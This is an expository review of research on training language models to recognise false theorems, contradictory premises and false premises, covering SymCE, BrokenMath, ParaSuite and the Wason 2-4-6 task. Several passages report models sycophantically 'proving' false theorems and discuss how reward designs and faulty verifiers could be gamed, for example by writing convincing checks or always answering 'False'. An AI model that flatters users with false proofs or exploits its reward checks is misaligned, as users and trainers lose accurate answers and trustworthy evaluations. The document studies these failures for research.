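After imitation, the model recognised none of the 347 theorems under the training prompt with any of the four seeds. One theorem was that a sequence of continuous functions has a continuous limit under a suitable convergence assumption. The model answered with the functions xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1, a famous counterexample to the version without the assumption, because their limit is 0 except at x = 1, where it is 1. The sequence does not meet this assumption, so it does not refute the theorem.

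The score of zero is partly expected, because every imitation example answered this prompt with a counterexample, and a model that had learned the pattern perfectly would never write NONE. The explicit question is a better test of whether the damage spread beyond one prompt, and it did. On the reference seed, the untrained model wrongly called 2.6% of the true theorems false, compared with 70% for the imitation-trained model.

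The collapse also occurred in a second model, Gemma-3-4B. Imitation reduced its recognition of true theorems from 40% to 0% under the training prompt and from 49% to 1% under the explicit question. A second run scored 0% on both. With reinforcement learning on a single seed, Gemma reached 53% on the explicit question with the dense reward and 59% with the sparse one. The roughly 33-point difference between the rewards under the training prompt comes from the four Qwen runs, where the sparse reward was ahead every time, by 22 to 42 points.

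These results show the effect of imitating one-sided data. Zouak and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative, which is to include true theorems with NONE as the example answer. They argue that this would change the data and remove the phenomenon under study, but anyone trying to train a useful model would want to remove it. The experiment gives little reason to think that imitation must do this damage when the examples include both true and false theorems.

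### Why the two rewards produced different models

Zouak and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit for meeting the hypotheses. With the dense reward, a partly correct witness always earns more than NONE. With the sparse reward, a wrong witness and NONE earn the same, so an uncertain model may answer NONE. The failure categories fit this account. On the false conjectures, the model answered NONE 0% of the time after SFT, 2% after dense training and 10% after sparse training. The dense version's remaining failures included more witnesses like 9, which satisfy the hypotheses but don't refute the conjecture.

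But the two weight sets differ in more than partial credit, because the dense reward also penalises NONE by 0.30. A failed refutation that meets every hypothesis earns 0.55 more than NONE, of which 0.25 comes from partial credit and 0.30 from the penalty. If the partial credit were zero and nothing else changed, the group of four answers above would have advantages of +1.33, +0.30, −0.18 and −1.45, and training would still favour 9 over NONE. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the reward's treatment of abstention matters, but it cannot show that partial credit was the cause.

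The penalty for unparseable answers may explain why NONE became more common under the sparse reward. A wrong witness and NONE both earn 0, and that tie alone gives the model no reason to prefer NONE. But a witness can also contain a coding error and earn −1, while NONE always parses. The expected sparse reward for attempting a witness is therefore the chance that it negates the conclusion minus the chance that it is unparseable, so NONE is the better choice whenever a coding error is more likely than success.

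Under the dense reward, a well-formed attempt earns 0.10 even if it meets no hypothesis. Even a model that never meets a hypothesis therefore does better by attempting than by answering NONE, unless more than 27% of its attempts are unparseable.

The training curves fit this explanation. At step 80 of about 1,750, the average reward was about −0.20 in both runs, and it rose above zero by about step 240. In the sparse run, NONE earned a reward of 0, so it scored better than the average answer during those early steps. In the dense run, NONE was only about average at step 80 and fell below average after that. GRPO compares answers within a group, so these overall averages are only a rough guide. Repeating the sparse run without the penalty for unparseable text would test the explanation directly.

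Some outside evidence suggests that giving wrong answers and refusals the same reward is not enough to preserve refusals. Zouak and colleagues liken the collapse after SFT to the "hallucination tax", but Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured that effect after reinforcement learning, in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. Their reward gave zero for both wrong answers and refusals, and refusals of unanswerable questions still fell by more than 80%.

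### Recognising a true theorem or declining to answer

A model may answer NONE because it has judged a theorem to be true, or just because it has failed to find a counterexample. Part of the repair may therefore come from the model abstaining more often. A model that always answered NONE would score 100% on the true theorems.

Of the 347 true theorems, 197 came from the test set, and their altered versions had not appeared in training. On the reference seed, the sparse-trained model answered NONE to 61% of these true theorems and to 10% of the false test conjectures. The corresponding figures for the dense version were 27% and 2%. Since the true and false statements differ by a single hypothesis, the sparse-trained model's 51-point gap is good evidence that it answered NONE selectively. It had not necessarily proved anything, because a search for a counterexample to a true theorem always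 fails, and a model could give up more often on those.

Because it abstained more often, the sparse version missed some refutations. One test conjecture concerned the minimal polynomial of √a + √b, the lowest-degree polynomial over the base field that has this number as a root. The original theorem gives a polynomial of degree four and requires that a not be a square. The conjecture dropped that requirement, and the dense version refuted it with a = 1 and b = 2 over the rational numbers. The sum is then 1 + √2, which is a root of x² − 2x − 1, so the degree-four polynomial is not minimal. The sparse version abstained by answering NONE.

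Over the whole test set, however, the dense version's lead was only about 2 points on average. Most of the sparse version's additional NONE answers must therefore have replaced attempts that would have failed anyway. If half the statements were true and half false, then at the reference-seed rates the sparse version would respond correctly to about 58% of them and the dense version to 42%. The imitation-trained model would respond correctly to only 17%, down from 29% before any of this training.

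The advantage of the sparse reward nearly disappears when the prompt explicitly asks whether the theorem is true. It averaged 4 points, with a standard deviation of 15, and was negative for one of the four seeds. When asked for a verdict, the dense-trained model answered "true" almost as often as the sparse-trained one, but when asked for a counterexample, it supplied one. So the dense reward seems to have changed how the model responds to requests for counterexamples more than its ability to judge a theorem. This failure is smaller than the 33-point gap suggests, but it still matters in practice because people usually ask for counterexamples to claims whose truth they do not know.

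Even the explicit scores need to be interpreted with some care, because the probe contains only true theorems. A model that simply answered "true" more often would score higher without being any better at telling true theorems from false ones.

Whether the sparse-trained model surpassed the original one depends on how the answers are scored. Under the explicit question, the original model gave no verdict on 62% of the theorems because it reached the token limit in the middle of its reasoning. The main results count these as failures. An earlier, more permissive scoring rule took the last "true" or "false" anywhere in the text as the answer:

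| Training prompt, reference seed | Strict scoring | Permissive scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27% | 86% |
| After SFT | 0% | 0% |
| Dense reward | 34% | 37% |
| Sparse reward | 65% | 69% |

The permissive rule probably credits the original model with verdicts it never reached, but the strict rule treats unfinished reasoning as a failure to recognise the theorem. Zouak and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of rule affects whether reinforcement learning improves on the original model. Giving the original model enough tokens to finish would settle this. The collapse after SFT and the gap between the two rewards appear under both rules.

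### Whether imitation caused ordinary forgetting

Neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old kind of data into the new training. If the collapse in SymCE is just forgetting, replay should help prevent it.

Zouak and colleagues reply that the loss was selective, since the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 13% to 55% after SFT while its recognition of true theorems fell to zero. They add that the later recovery exceeded the starting level, even though the training data contained no true theorems. Forgetting also does not explain why two rewards applied to the same model gave such different results.

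The argument from selectivity is weak, because Jin and colleagues found selective losses that are naturally described as forgetting. They trained models on a game of combining the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In one test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. As imitation continued, accuracy under the training rule kept rising, while accuracy under the changed rule peaked early and then fell. Reinforcement learning recovered part of the lost accuracy, but only from a limited range of starting points, and generally did not raise it above the early peak.

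The same pattern appeared on broader tests. After imitation on mathematical reasoning, Qwen-2.5-7B's average score on tasks unlike the training data fell from a peak of 55.3 to 51.1. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 54.6.

The argument that the repair exceeded the starting point depends on strict scoring. Under permissive scoring, recognition falls from 86% to 0% and then recovers to 69%, which looks much like the partial recovery that Jin and colleagues describe.

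The comparison of the two rewards is the strongest part of the reply. The data and the starting model were the same, so the reward must account for the difference. But this only explains how much of the ability came back, and forgetting could still have caused the collapse during imitation.

### Transfer to ordinary mathematics

Zouak and colleagues also tested the models on standard mathematics benchmarks that did not appear in the training data:

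| Benchmark | Before training | After SFT | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (1,319 problems) | 83% | 82% | 88% | 88% |
| MATH-500 (500) | 13% | 55% | 65% | 65% |
| College mathematics from MMLU (100) | 34% | 54% | 70% | 72% |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 0% | 7% | 8% | 8% |

They interpret these gains as evidence that counterexample reasoning is a basic mathematical skill that ordinary training neglects. The 52-point gain on MATH-500 is the most striking, but they accept that part of it comes from learning the required answer format. Most of it probably does not reflect new ability. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the same Qwen3-4B a score of 97.0% on MATH-500 when it reasons at length and 84.8% when it does not, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The best SymCE score, 65%, is well below both. On AIME 2024, a hard competition, the report gives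 73.8% and 25.0% respectively, against 8% after SymCE training. The starting score of 13% on MATH-500 therefore reflects the format and length of the answers more than the model's mathematical ability.

GSM8K is a fairer test because the model already formatted its answers correctly and SFT did not raise its score. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 83% to 88%, or by roughly 66 problems, and results varied by only a point or two between seeds. The gain therefore came from the reinforcement stage, but its cause is less certain. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, a version of the model with only its initial pretraining scored 87.8% on the same benchmark under a different testing procedure. The extra five points may therefore reflect another ability the model already had. To show that counterexamples were responsible, the team would need to compare SymCE with the same amount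 of reinforcement learning on ordinary problems.

### How reliable the verifiers are

Another model wrote the verifier programs, so a faulty program could reward false refutations, and training could then teach the model to exploit the fault. To check, one of the paper's authors reviewed 177 verifier decisions on answers from the trained models and agreed with 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections, or 97.7% in total. With a sample of this size, an error rate from about 1% to 6% is plausible. The review covered outputs from both reinforcement-trained versions, so it is also decent evidence against widespread exploitation of bad verifiers.

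Two of the four disagreements involved accepted witnesses. One satisfied the remaining hypotheses but did not negate the conclusion, and the other described a badly constructed field. In the third, a correct witness was rejected because the prompt's description had led the model to write it in a form the program could not read. In the fourth, the conjecture was still true after the hypothesis was dropped, so the model had been right to answer NONE.

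Zouak and colleagues conclude that the review found no errors in the verifiers' logic. That is hard to reconcile with the first disagreement, in which the program accepted something that was not a counterexample. It is also hard to reconcile with the true conjecture, because a conjecture entered SymCE only if some witness had passed its program.

In several correct rejections, the reviewer noted that the mathematical idea was right and only the Python was wrong. The reviewer commented on just 9 of the 76 rejections, so it is unclear how common this was. Some of the improvement on false conjectures may therefore come from writing better Python.

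One author, who helped build the system, made all the judgements, so there is no measure of agreement between reviewers. An independent check of a few hundred more decisions would cost little compared with the training.

The larger uncertainty is scale. The models in both families had 4 billion parameters, and all the training used GRPO and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Zouak and colleagues could not do full training on their single graphics card, and they call scale the most important question they leave open. A larger model might find more valid witnesses and write fewer broken ones. The two rewards would then differ less often, and the gap between their results could shrink. But the gap might persist on conjectures hard enough that the larger model usually fails.

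## Contradictory premises and false theorems presented as true

The SymCE training prompt was a request for a counterexample, which suggested that the statement was false. Most questions contain no such hint. A user may state premises that cannot all be true, or ask for a proof of a false theorem, and expect an ordinary answer. The useful response is to report the problem, but the user has not asked the model to look for one.

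### Logic inertia

*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) studied contradictory premises using small systems of facts and rules. In the basic example, Anne is green or blue. Anyone green is cold, anyone blue is cold, anyone cold is rough, anyone rough is young, and anyone young is nice. It follows that Anne is cold, rough, young and nice. The contradictory version adds the fact that Anne is not cold or not nice.

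By the benchmark's convention, nothing can be deduced from contradictory premises, so the right answer to every question about them is "False". Three models without the new training solved every ordinary problem but none with contradictory premises. The team calls this logic inertia, meaning that a model keeps following a learned chain of deduction even though the premises conflict.

The zero partly reflects strict scoring. An instance counts as solved only if every answer in it is right, so a single "True" fails the whole instance. GPT-4o's reported score of 56.0% uses a more lenient measure, the share of 800 separate questions answered correctly. With four questions per instance, its score under the stricter rule could be anywhere from 0% to 56%.

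Given the premises "A implies B", "A" and "not B", GPT-4o often noted the inconsistency but mistakenly concluded B anyway.

### Training a model to check the premises first

Bao and colleagues trained two Qwen models in four stages. In the first, the models imitated about 11,200 examples that all begin with a step that verifies the facts. The second was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make one text in each pair more probable relative to the other. For contradictory premises, the preferred text identifies the contradiction and stops, while the rejected text states that the premises are consistent and continues.

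The third stage penalises the model if its predictions change when the rules are reworded equivalently, such as "if not cold, then not green" for "if green, then cold". The fourth is reinforcement learning. A program applies the rules to the facts until it can derive nothing new, and the model receives +1 if its final answer matches the program's and −1 otherwise. Half of each training batch consists of ordinary instances, so the model would not score well by always answering "False".

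The table shows the share of instances solved. In the "missing rule" version, the team deleted a rule that the conclusions depend on.

| Model and stage | Ordinary | Missing rule | Contradiction | Several rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, imitation and DPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.635 |
| + rewording penalty | 0.812 | 0.590 | 0.344 | 0.993 |
| + reinforcement learning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.773 |
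| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 0.333 | 0.460 | 0.656 | 0.006 |
| + rewording penalty | 0.549 | 0.503 | 0.344 | 1.000 |
| + reinforcement learning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The smaller model could already handle the contradictions after imitation and DPO. The rewording penalty then made it less sensitive to changes in the rules, including changes that should alter the answer, and reinforcement learning restored that sensitivity. In the larger model, however, reinforcement learning raised the contradiction score well above its starting value. The table does not include reinforcement learning applied directly after DPO, which would show whether the third stage was worth including.

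The reward depends only on the final "True" or "False", so a model that wrote "the premises are consistent" and then answered "False" would receive the same +1 as one that found the contradiction. This casts doubt on Bao and colleagues' argument that a deterministic reward leaves the model nothing to exploit. Only the first two stages favour text that reports the contradiction.

The benchmark also could not detect a model that simply treats any extra fact as a contradiction. Its four kinds of change delete a redundant rule, delete an essential rule, add a contradictory fact, or reword the rules, but none adds a consistent fact. A model could therefore get a perfect score with this shortcut, especially since all the instances come from one template. Adding consistent facts to some instances would be an easy way to test for it.

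The team tested transfer with a smaller model on two collections of ordinary sentences. Accuracy rose from 58.5% with standard imitation to 98.2% on LogicNLI, and from 34.1% to 89.4% on MNLI. These scores cover only examples that contain a contradiction, so a model that always reported one would have scored 100%. The results show that the model detects more contradictions, but they don't measure how often it reports one where none exists.

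Some of the paper's numbers also need explaining. One comparison model, trained on mixed data without the verification step, scores 0.972 on contradictions in one table and 0.000 in another. Both Qwen models score 0.344 after the third stage, and the larger one scored 0.656 earlier. Those two scores add up to 1. This could be a coincidence, but it would also happen if the models gave one constant answer and the labels were not all "False" as described.

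### Why a valid derivation is not enough

Bao and colleagues propose replacing their program with Lean, which could check richer mathematics. A natural reward would then pay for any derivation that Lean accepts. This fails when the premises conflict, because they imply every statement. The team's own example has three premises:

1. All men are mortal.
2. Socrates is a man.
3. Socrates is not mortal.

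Applying the first premise to the second proves that Socrates is mortal. The third premise is that he is not mortal. By the principle of explosion, the premises also prove that Socrates is a fish. Lean would accept proofs of all three conclusions.

| What the model proves | Reward for any valid proof | Reward for exposing the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates is mortal | 1 | 0 |
| Socrates is not mortal | 1 | 0 |
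| Socrates is a fish | 1 | 0 |
| The premises contradict each other | 1 | 1 |

If GRPO sampled these four outputs, the first reward would give each an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. The second would give the last output an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58.

To expose the contradiction in Lean, the model has to prove `False`, which can be proved only if the assumptions conflict. The proof derives that Socrates is mortal from the first two premises, then combines this with the third. A false alarm is impossible if the Lean version states the premises correctly.

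It is difficult to choose what to ask the model to prove. The Socrates script sets `False` as the goal in advance, so a model that stops at "Socrates is mortal" fails, but in ordinary use nobody knows beforehand whether the premises conflict. The team claims that any output answering "True" to a question would be penalised, because a proof of an arbitrary statement has to go through the contradiction. This holds for the fish example, but "Socrates is mortal" follows from two consistent premises, so its proof doesn't need the contradiction.

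In the team's own test, 12 of the 187 benchmark questions it translated into Lean had contradictory premises and a "true" answer that followed by ordinary deduction. Lean accepted all 12, although the training labels for such questions are "False". Trainers therefore have to rule out a contradiction in the premises before rewarding an answer. A program can do this for small rule systems, and trainers can also plant contradictions and record where they are. For mathematics in general, failing to find a contradiction does not prove that there isn't one.

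No model has yet been trained with the Lean reward. Bao and colleagues tested it on eight handwritten Socrates derivations and on the 187 translated questions. Lean gave the expected verdict on all eight derivations. On the questions, it matched 104 of 105 "true" labels but only 30 of 82 "false" ones. The benchmark labels a statement false when it cannot be derived, whereas Lean requires a proof of the opposite. The paper leaves full training with Lean to future work, so all of its training results come from the simpler program.

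### Rewarding models for finding paradoxes

In *ParaSuite*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on paradoxes, where assuming a statement is true leads to its being false, and assuming it is false leads to its being true. They started from 60 well-known paradoxes, used GPT-4o to generate about 4,900 candidates, and kept 1,917. Half of the main score is for the verdict on whether there is a contradiction, and a quarter is for each of the two derivations.

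Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.600 to 0.720 after imitation, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.798. The reward includes a large penalty for denying that a contradiction exists and a bonus for each verified step that derives one.

To verify each step, GPT-4o translates the earlier statements and the new conclusion into logic. Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then tests whether the earlier statements could be true while the conclusion is false. If that is impossible, the conclusion follows.

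The Socrates example shows a weakness in this test. Once the earlier statements conflict, they cannot all be true whatever the conclusion is, so every further step passes, even "Socrates is a fish." Reaching a contradiction is the goal of the exercise, but as soon as the model does so, the reward stops distinguishing good steps from bad ones. Using Z3 to check whether the earlier statements are consistent by themselves would identify these cases.

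The penalty for denial could also teach a model to report contradictions that don't exist. In SymCE, a penalty for answering NONE similarly favoured attempted refutations even when they failed. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the trained model claims to find a contradiction in an ordinary consistent statement.

Even some paradoxes have disputed answers. One question asks whether an omnipotent being can create a task that it cannot complete. A model answered that the being cannot, and that this does not limit its omnipotence, so there is no contradiction. The model explained that omnipotence does not include doing the logically impossible. The explanation received full credit but the verdict was marked wrong, although many philosophers would accept both.

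### The same contradiction with a different right answer

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tests sixteen open-weight models without training them. Each problem is a chain of rules about meaningless symbols: if X0 then X1, if X1 then X2, and so on up to X5. The prompt states that X0 holds and that X2 is false, and asks whether X5 is true. The model has to derive X2 before it can notice the conflict. It can answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and only "Indeterminate" counts as correct.

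Most models had 40 trials, 20 with the contradiction stated before the chain and 20 with it stated after. The table gives the number of correct answers for some of them:

| Model | Contradiction first | Contradiction last | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 29 of 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 29 of 40 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, with reasoning | 10 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 27 of 40 |
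| Qwen3.5-9B | 5 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 17 of 40 |
| Gemma 4 12B, with reasoning | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 40 |
| Each of five small instruction-tuned models | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 40 |

The instruction-tuned models give short answers, while the reasoning models can first write out their steps. Two larger instruction-tuned models did no better than the small ones, together giving one correct answer in 640 trials. No reasoning model reached the benchmark's 95% threshold. A score of 29 correct answers out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from 57% to 84%, so the order of the better models means little. One model had only seven usable trials.

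All seven instruction-tuned models answered every trial correctly on consistent chains of 128 steps, so they could do the deduction itself. Reasoning at length seems to help with contradictions, but Gemma 4 12B shows that it is not sufficient. The instruction-tuned models were also limited to 128 output tokens, while the reasoning models had 6,144 or more, so the comparison does not separate the effect of training from the effect of having more tokens for checking.

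A model that scores zero may still have noticed the contradiction. Models are told to answer from the rules alone, but not that "Indeterminate" is the answer when premises conflict. "True" follows validly from the rules and X0, and it was the right answer in the rest of the benchmark. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot establish whether a model detected the conflict.

The two benchmarks also require different answers when premises conflict. A model that learned from Conflict-Aware Fusion to halt and answer "False" would score zero on the other benchmark, even if it found every contradiction. Asking models to name the conflicting premises would measure detection more directly than either label.

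### Proofs of false theorems

A false theorem can be harder to catch than contradictory premises because no part of the question contradicts another. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) contains 504 such theorems, adapted from 2025 competition problems. GPT-5-mini used each problem's solution to write a plausible false version, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist refined the statements and removed weak ones. For example, the task in one USA Mathematical Olympiad problem is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, which the altered version changes to proving that it has none.

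The prompt asks the model to prove the false theorem. A response fails if it offers a proof of that theorem, which the paper calls sycophancy. It passes if it identifies the statement as false or proves the original theorem instead, even without mentioning the change. GPT-5-mini grades each response three times, and the majority grade matched human labels on 95% of 250 responses.

The table gives the results for six of the ten models. The last two columns cover only the problems that require a proof and divide them by whether the model could solve the original:

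| Model | "Proved" the false theorem | Solved the original | "Proved" it, original solved | "Proved" it, original unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 58.2% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.7% | 47.4% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| o4-mini | 46.6% | 43.8% | 37.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6% | 33.5% | 43.8% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1% | 37.6% | 55.6% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 48.4% | 57.3% | 70.9% |

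GPT-5 had the lowest rate of the ten models. Stronger models generally gave fewer false proofs, but DeepSeek-V3.1 solved more of the original problems than gpt-oss-120b and still "proved" twice as many false theorems. All ten models are from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

Most models failed more often on problems they could not solve, as expected. The failures on solved problems are more worrying. Even when GPT-5 could prove the original theorem, it offered a proof of the altered, false version about a fifth of the time. It had the mathematical ability to notice the error, so the wording of the request must have mattered.

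This is the reverse of the failure in SymCE, where models asked for a counterexample offered one for true theorems. In both cases, the model produces the requested output without first determining whether the statement is true.

Petrov and colleagues also tested the effect of presenting a false theorem as the model's own work. They asked the model for a new theorem, replaced its reply with a false one from the benchmark, and then asked it for a proof. The rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. The setting is artificial, but it is directly relevant to self-correction, because a model reviewing its draft is also reading a claim presented as its own.

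### Which remedies reduced false proofs

The simplest remedy was to instruct the model to check the problem before solving it. This cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs by 34.1 points, bringing it close to the best models, so it could evidently find many of the errors already. However, most of the gains came from responses that solved the intended problem without saying that the stated one was false. The user would get a correct proof of a different theorem and might not notice.

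Petrov and colleagues tried several other remedies on two Qwen models:

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of four answers, with the model as judge | −5.4 points | −8.6 points |
| Repeatedly verify and revise one answer | −12.5 points | −7.6 points |

When picking among four answers, the models often chose a false proof over an honest answer. Both therefore still gave false proofs much more often than they would have if an honest answer had been chosen whenever there was one. Choosing by self-reported confidence helped little. The largest improvement was 6.4 points, when the larger model took the *least* confident of sixteen answers.

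The team also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own responses, selecting those that identified an altered theorem as false or attempted a valid one. From about 13,000 such responses, the team drew a smaller training set of 90% false theorems and 10% valid problems. The rate of false proofs fell from 55.6% to 51.0%, a difference of about 23 theorems. The automatic judge would misclassify roughly that many responses at a 5% error rate, although many of its errors would probably affect the results before and after fine-tuning alike.

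The share of original problems solved rose from 33.4% to 37.9%, so imitating mostly one-sided data did not cause a collapse here like the one on true statements in SymCE, where the imitation data contained no true theorems. A small share of valid problems may be enough to prevent the collapse, but the tasks differ too much to be sure, and nobody has run this comparison on SymCE itself.

### When translation hides the error

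Lean would reject a proof of a false theorem, but a user's question must first be translated into Lean, and the translation may change the statement. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FaithformBench* with 12,784 reasoning steps from mathematical solutions. They made an invalid version of each step, had eight models translate both versions, and used a prover to check whether the translations were true.

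Many of the invalid steps became provable. In one example, the condition was 3^x = 5, and the altered step gave 51 where the original had 45. The translator Kimina treated x as a real number in the original but as a natural number in the altered version. This made the premise impossible, since no natural number satisfies the condition. Any conclusion follows from an impossible premise, so Lean would have certified the error.

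All four translators trained specifically for Lean often turned invalid steps into true statements. Goedel, the best of the four at preserving correct steps, did so most often on the three harder sets of problems. It was trained to produce statements that can be proved, so the training may also reward repairing an error. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also made such repairs, but less often. These results are about translation, so they cannot be used to update the BrokenMath rates for 2026 models.

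The same risk applies to any reward that depends on a translated step, including the one in ParaSuite. Bao and colleagues largely avoided it because a fixed program translated their simple sentences. A trainer who uses a model to translate should test it on false statements as well as true ones.

### Paying for a refusal

An outcome reward can make models less likely to question a problem, even if refusals score no lower than wrong answers. Song, Shi and Zhao measured this effect, known as the hallucination tax, in models trained with reinforcement learning.

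The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. Suppose a question has an answer and the four outputs are a right answer, a wrong answer and two refusals. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The two attempts total +1.15 and the two refusals −1.15, so training favours attempting an answer. On a question without an answer, a wrong answer and a refusal both get zero, so training does nothing to counter that preference. The obvious remedy is to include questions with false premises and reward the model for rejecting them.

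*Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) addresses false premises in questions about photographs. For example, someone might ask who is standing next to the blue car when the car in the picture is red. Models generated the data by extracting a fact from an image and writing a question that assumes either that fact or a false replacement. The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by imitation, then by GRPO with rewards for the required format, the right answer and good reasoning.

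Another language model grades whether the reasoning steps are coherent, are relevant to the question, and support the final answer. This grading is aimed at outputs like GPT-4o's on contradictory premises, where the reasoning mentioned a problem that the answer didn't take into account.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions classified correctly | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| Reported false premises that were really false | 84.0% | 86.2% |
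| Accepted premises that were really true | 70.9% | 74.9% |

The three rates are consistent with one another if half of the questions contain a false premise. On that assumption, the model detected about 64% of false premises before training and 70% after, while its false alarm rate on true premises went from about 12% to 11%. The gain is modest, but the model did not simply become more likely to call any premise false. The transfer results for Conflict-Aware Fusion and the scores for ParaSuite cannot rule out that kind of general shift.

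The cause of the gain is less clear. The team did not report results after imitation alone or without the reasoning reward, so the extra data or the ordinary answer reward could account for the whole gain. The grader's criteria also concern the coherence of the text. An explanation that the car is red, and that the question is therefore mistaken, is coherent whatever colour the car is. Only the answer reward depends on whether the premise was false, so a model could earn the reasoning reward by learning to write convincing checks.

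## Training models to test hypotheses by trying to break them

In the experiments on false theorems and contradictory premises, the model received the claim it had to reject. But a model working on an open question has to form its own hypotheses and choose evidence that could refute them. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well models choose this evidence in a game from psychology. They then fine-tuned two models to choose it better and tested whether the training also helped them correct mistakes in mathematics.

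### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the game in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). An experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. The player proposes other triples, and the experimenter says whether each one fits. The rule is only that the numbers increase, but most people first guess something narrower, such as "increasing by 2". A game might go like this:

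| Current guess | Triple tested | Does it fit the guess? | Experimenter's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing by 2 | 6, 8, 10 | Yes (compatible) | Yes |
| Increasing by 2 | 20, 22, 24 | Yes (compatible) | Yes |
| Increasing by 2 | 2, 4, 7 | No (incompatible) | Yes |
| Increasing | 7, 4, 2 | No (incompatible) | No |

The third test refutes the first guess, because 2, 4, 7 fits the rule without increasing by 2 each time. Triples like 6, 8, 10 could not have exposed the mistake, because any triple that increases by 2 also fits the actual rule, that the numbers increase.

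Wason divided the number of incompatible tests by the number of compatible ones, a ratio that Jhaveri and colleagues write as I:C. They count only tests made before the player first states the right rule, so this game has a ratio of 1/2, or 0.5. A low ratio is supposed to indicate confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes. Of Wason's 29 participants, the six whose first announced rule was correct had an average ratio of 1.79, compared with 0.24 for those whose first was wrong.

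### Results for eleven models

Jhaveri and colleagues tested models on 16 hidden rules about triples of numbers, such as "all odd", "descending" and "contains a prime". Each starting triple fits four of the rules, so the model cannot identify the hidden rule from it alone. In each of a game's 45 rounds, the model states a guess, proposes a triple and learns whether the triple fits the hidden rule, but it never learns whether the guess was right. One language model judges whether each guess matches the hidden rule, and another turns the guess into a Python function that classifies the proposed triple as compatible or incompatible with the guess. An author checked 200 decisions of each kind and agreed with at least 98.5%.

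The eleven models include three sizes of Qwen3, each counted once with thinking on (the model reasons at length before replying) and once with it off. With ordinary instructions, success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven made more compatible tests than incompatible ones.

| Model | Success, thinking off | Success, thinking on | I:C, thinking off | I:C, thinking on |
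|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Thinking raised success at every model size, but the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests fell by more than half. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B made nearly seven compatible tests for each incompatible one. The team concludes that the gains did not come from reduced confirmation bias. However, they write in the introduction that models with longer reasoning show less of this bias, and these pairs show the opposite.

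Across models and prompts, a higher ratio was correlated with greater success. This does not show which caused the other, because a player stuck on a wrong guess may keep proposing triples that fit it. Also, an unsolved game contributes 45 tests to the ratio, while a solved game usually contributes about ten, so the ratio mostly reflects games the model lost.

The definition of success is also generous, because a game counts as solved if any of the model's guesses was right, even if the model abandoned that guess in the next round. Models that often change their guesses therefore get more chances to succeed, and they are not penalized for wrongly rejecting a correct one.

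### Two prompts from psychology

Psychologists have found ways to help people with Wason's task, and Jhaveri and colleagues turned two of them into prompts. With "Think-in-Opposites", the model picks a feature of the example and proposes a triple with the opposite feature. If the example is 2, 4, 6, the model might test "even" with 3, 5, 7 and "equal gaps" with 2, 4, 7. If the new triple still fits the hidden rule, the feature is probably irrelevant. With "Dual-Goal", the model looks for two rules, one for the triples that fit, called DAX, and one for all the others, called MED.

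These prompts raised average success from 42% to 56% in the paper's headline result, which covers only the six models with thinking. Among the five models without thinking, average success rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal. Across all eleven models and both prompts, average success rose less, from 32% to 39%.

Part of the improvement may come from longer reasoning. Qwen3-8B wrote about 1,090 tokens per turn with the ordinary prompt and 1,720 with Think-in-Opposites. But longer reasoning cannot explain all of the improvement, because QwQ-32B wrote less with Think-in-Opposites and still improved from 50% to 59%.

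In another experiment, the team gave three Qwen models a list of the possible rules and said that each was equally likely. Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-14B's ratio of incompatible to compatible tests from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%. Qwen3-32B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 2.05, and its success rate from 77% to 79%. The team suggests that this version was too easy for strategy to matter much. Still, the results show that a model can greatly increase this ratio and find hardly any more rules.

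### When a compatible test can refute a guess

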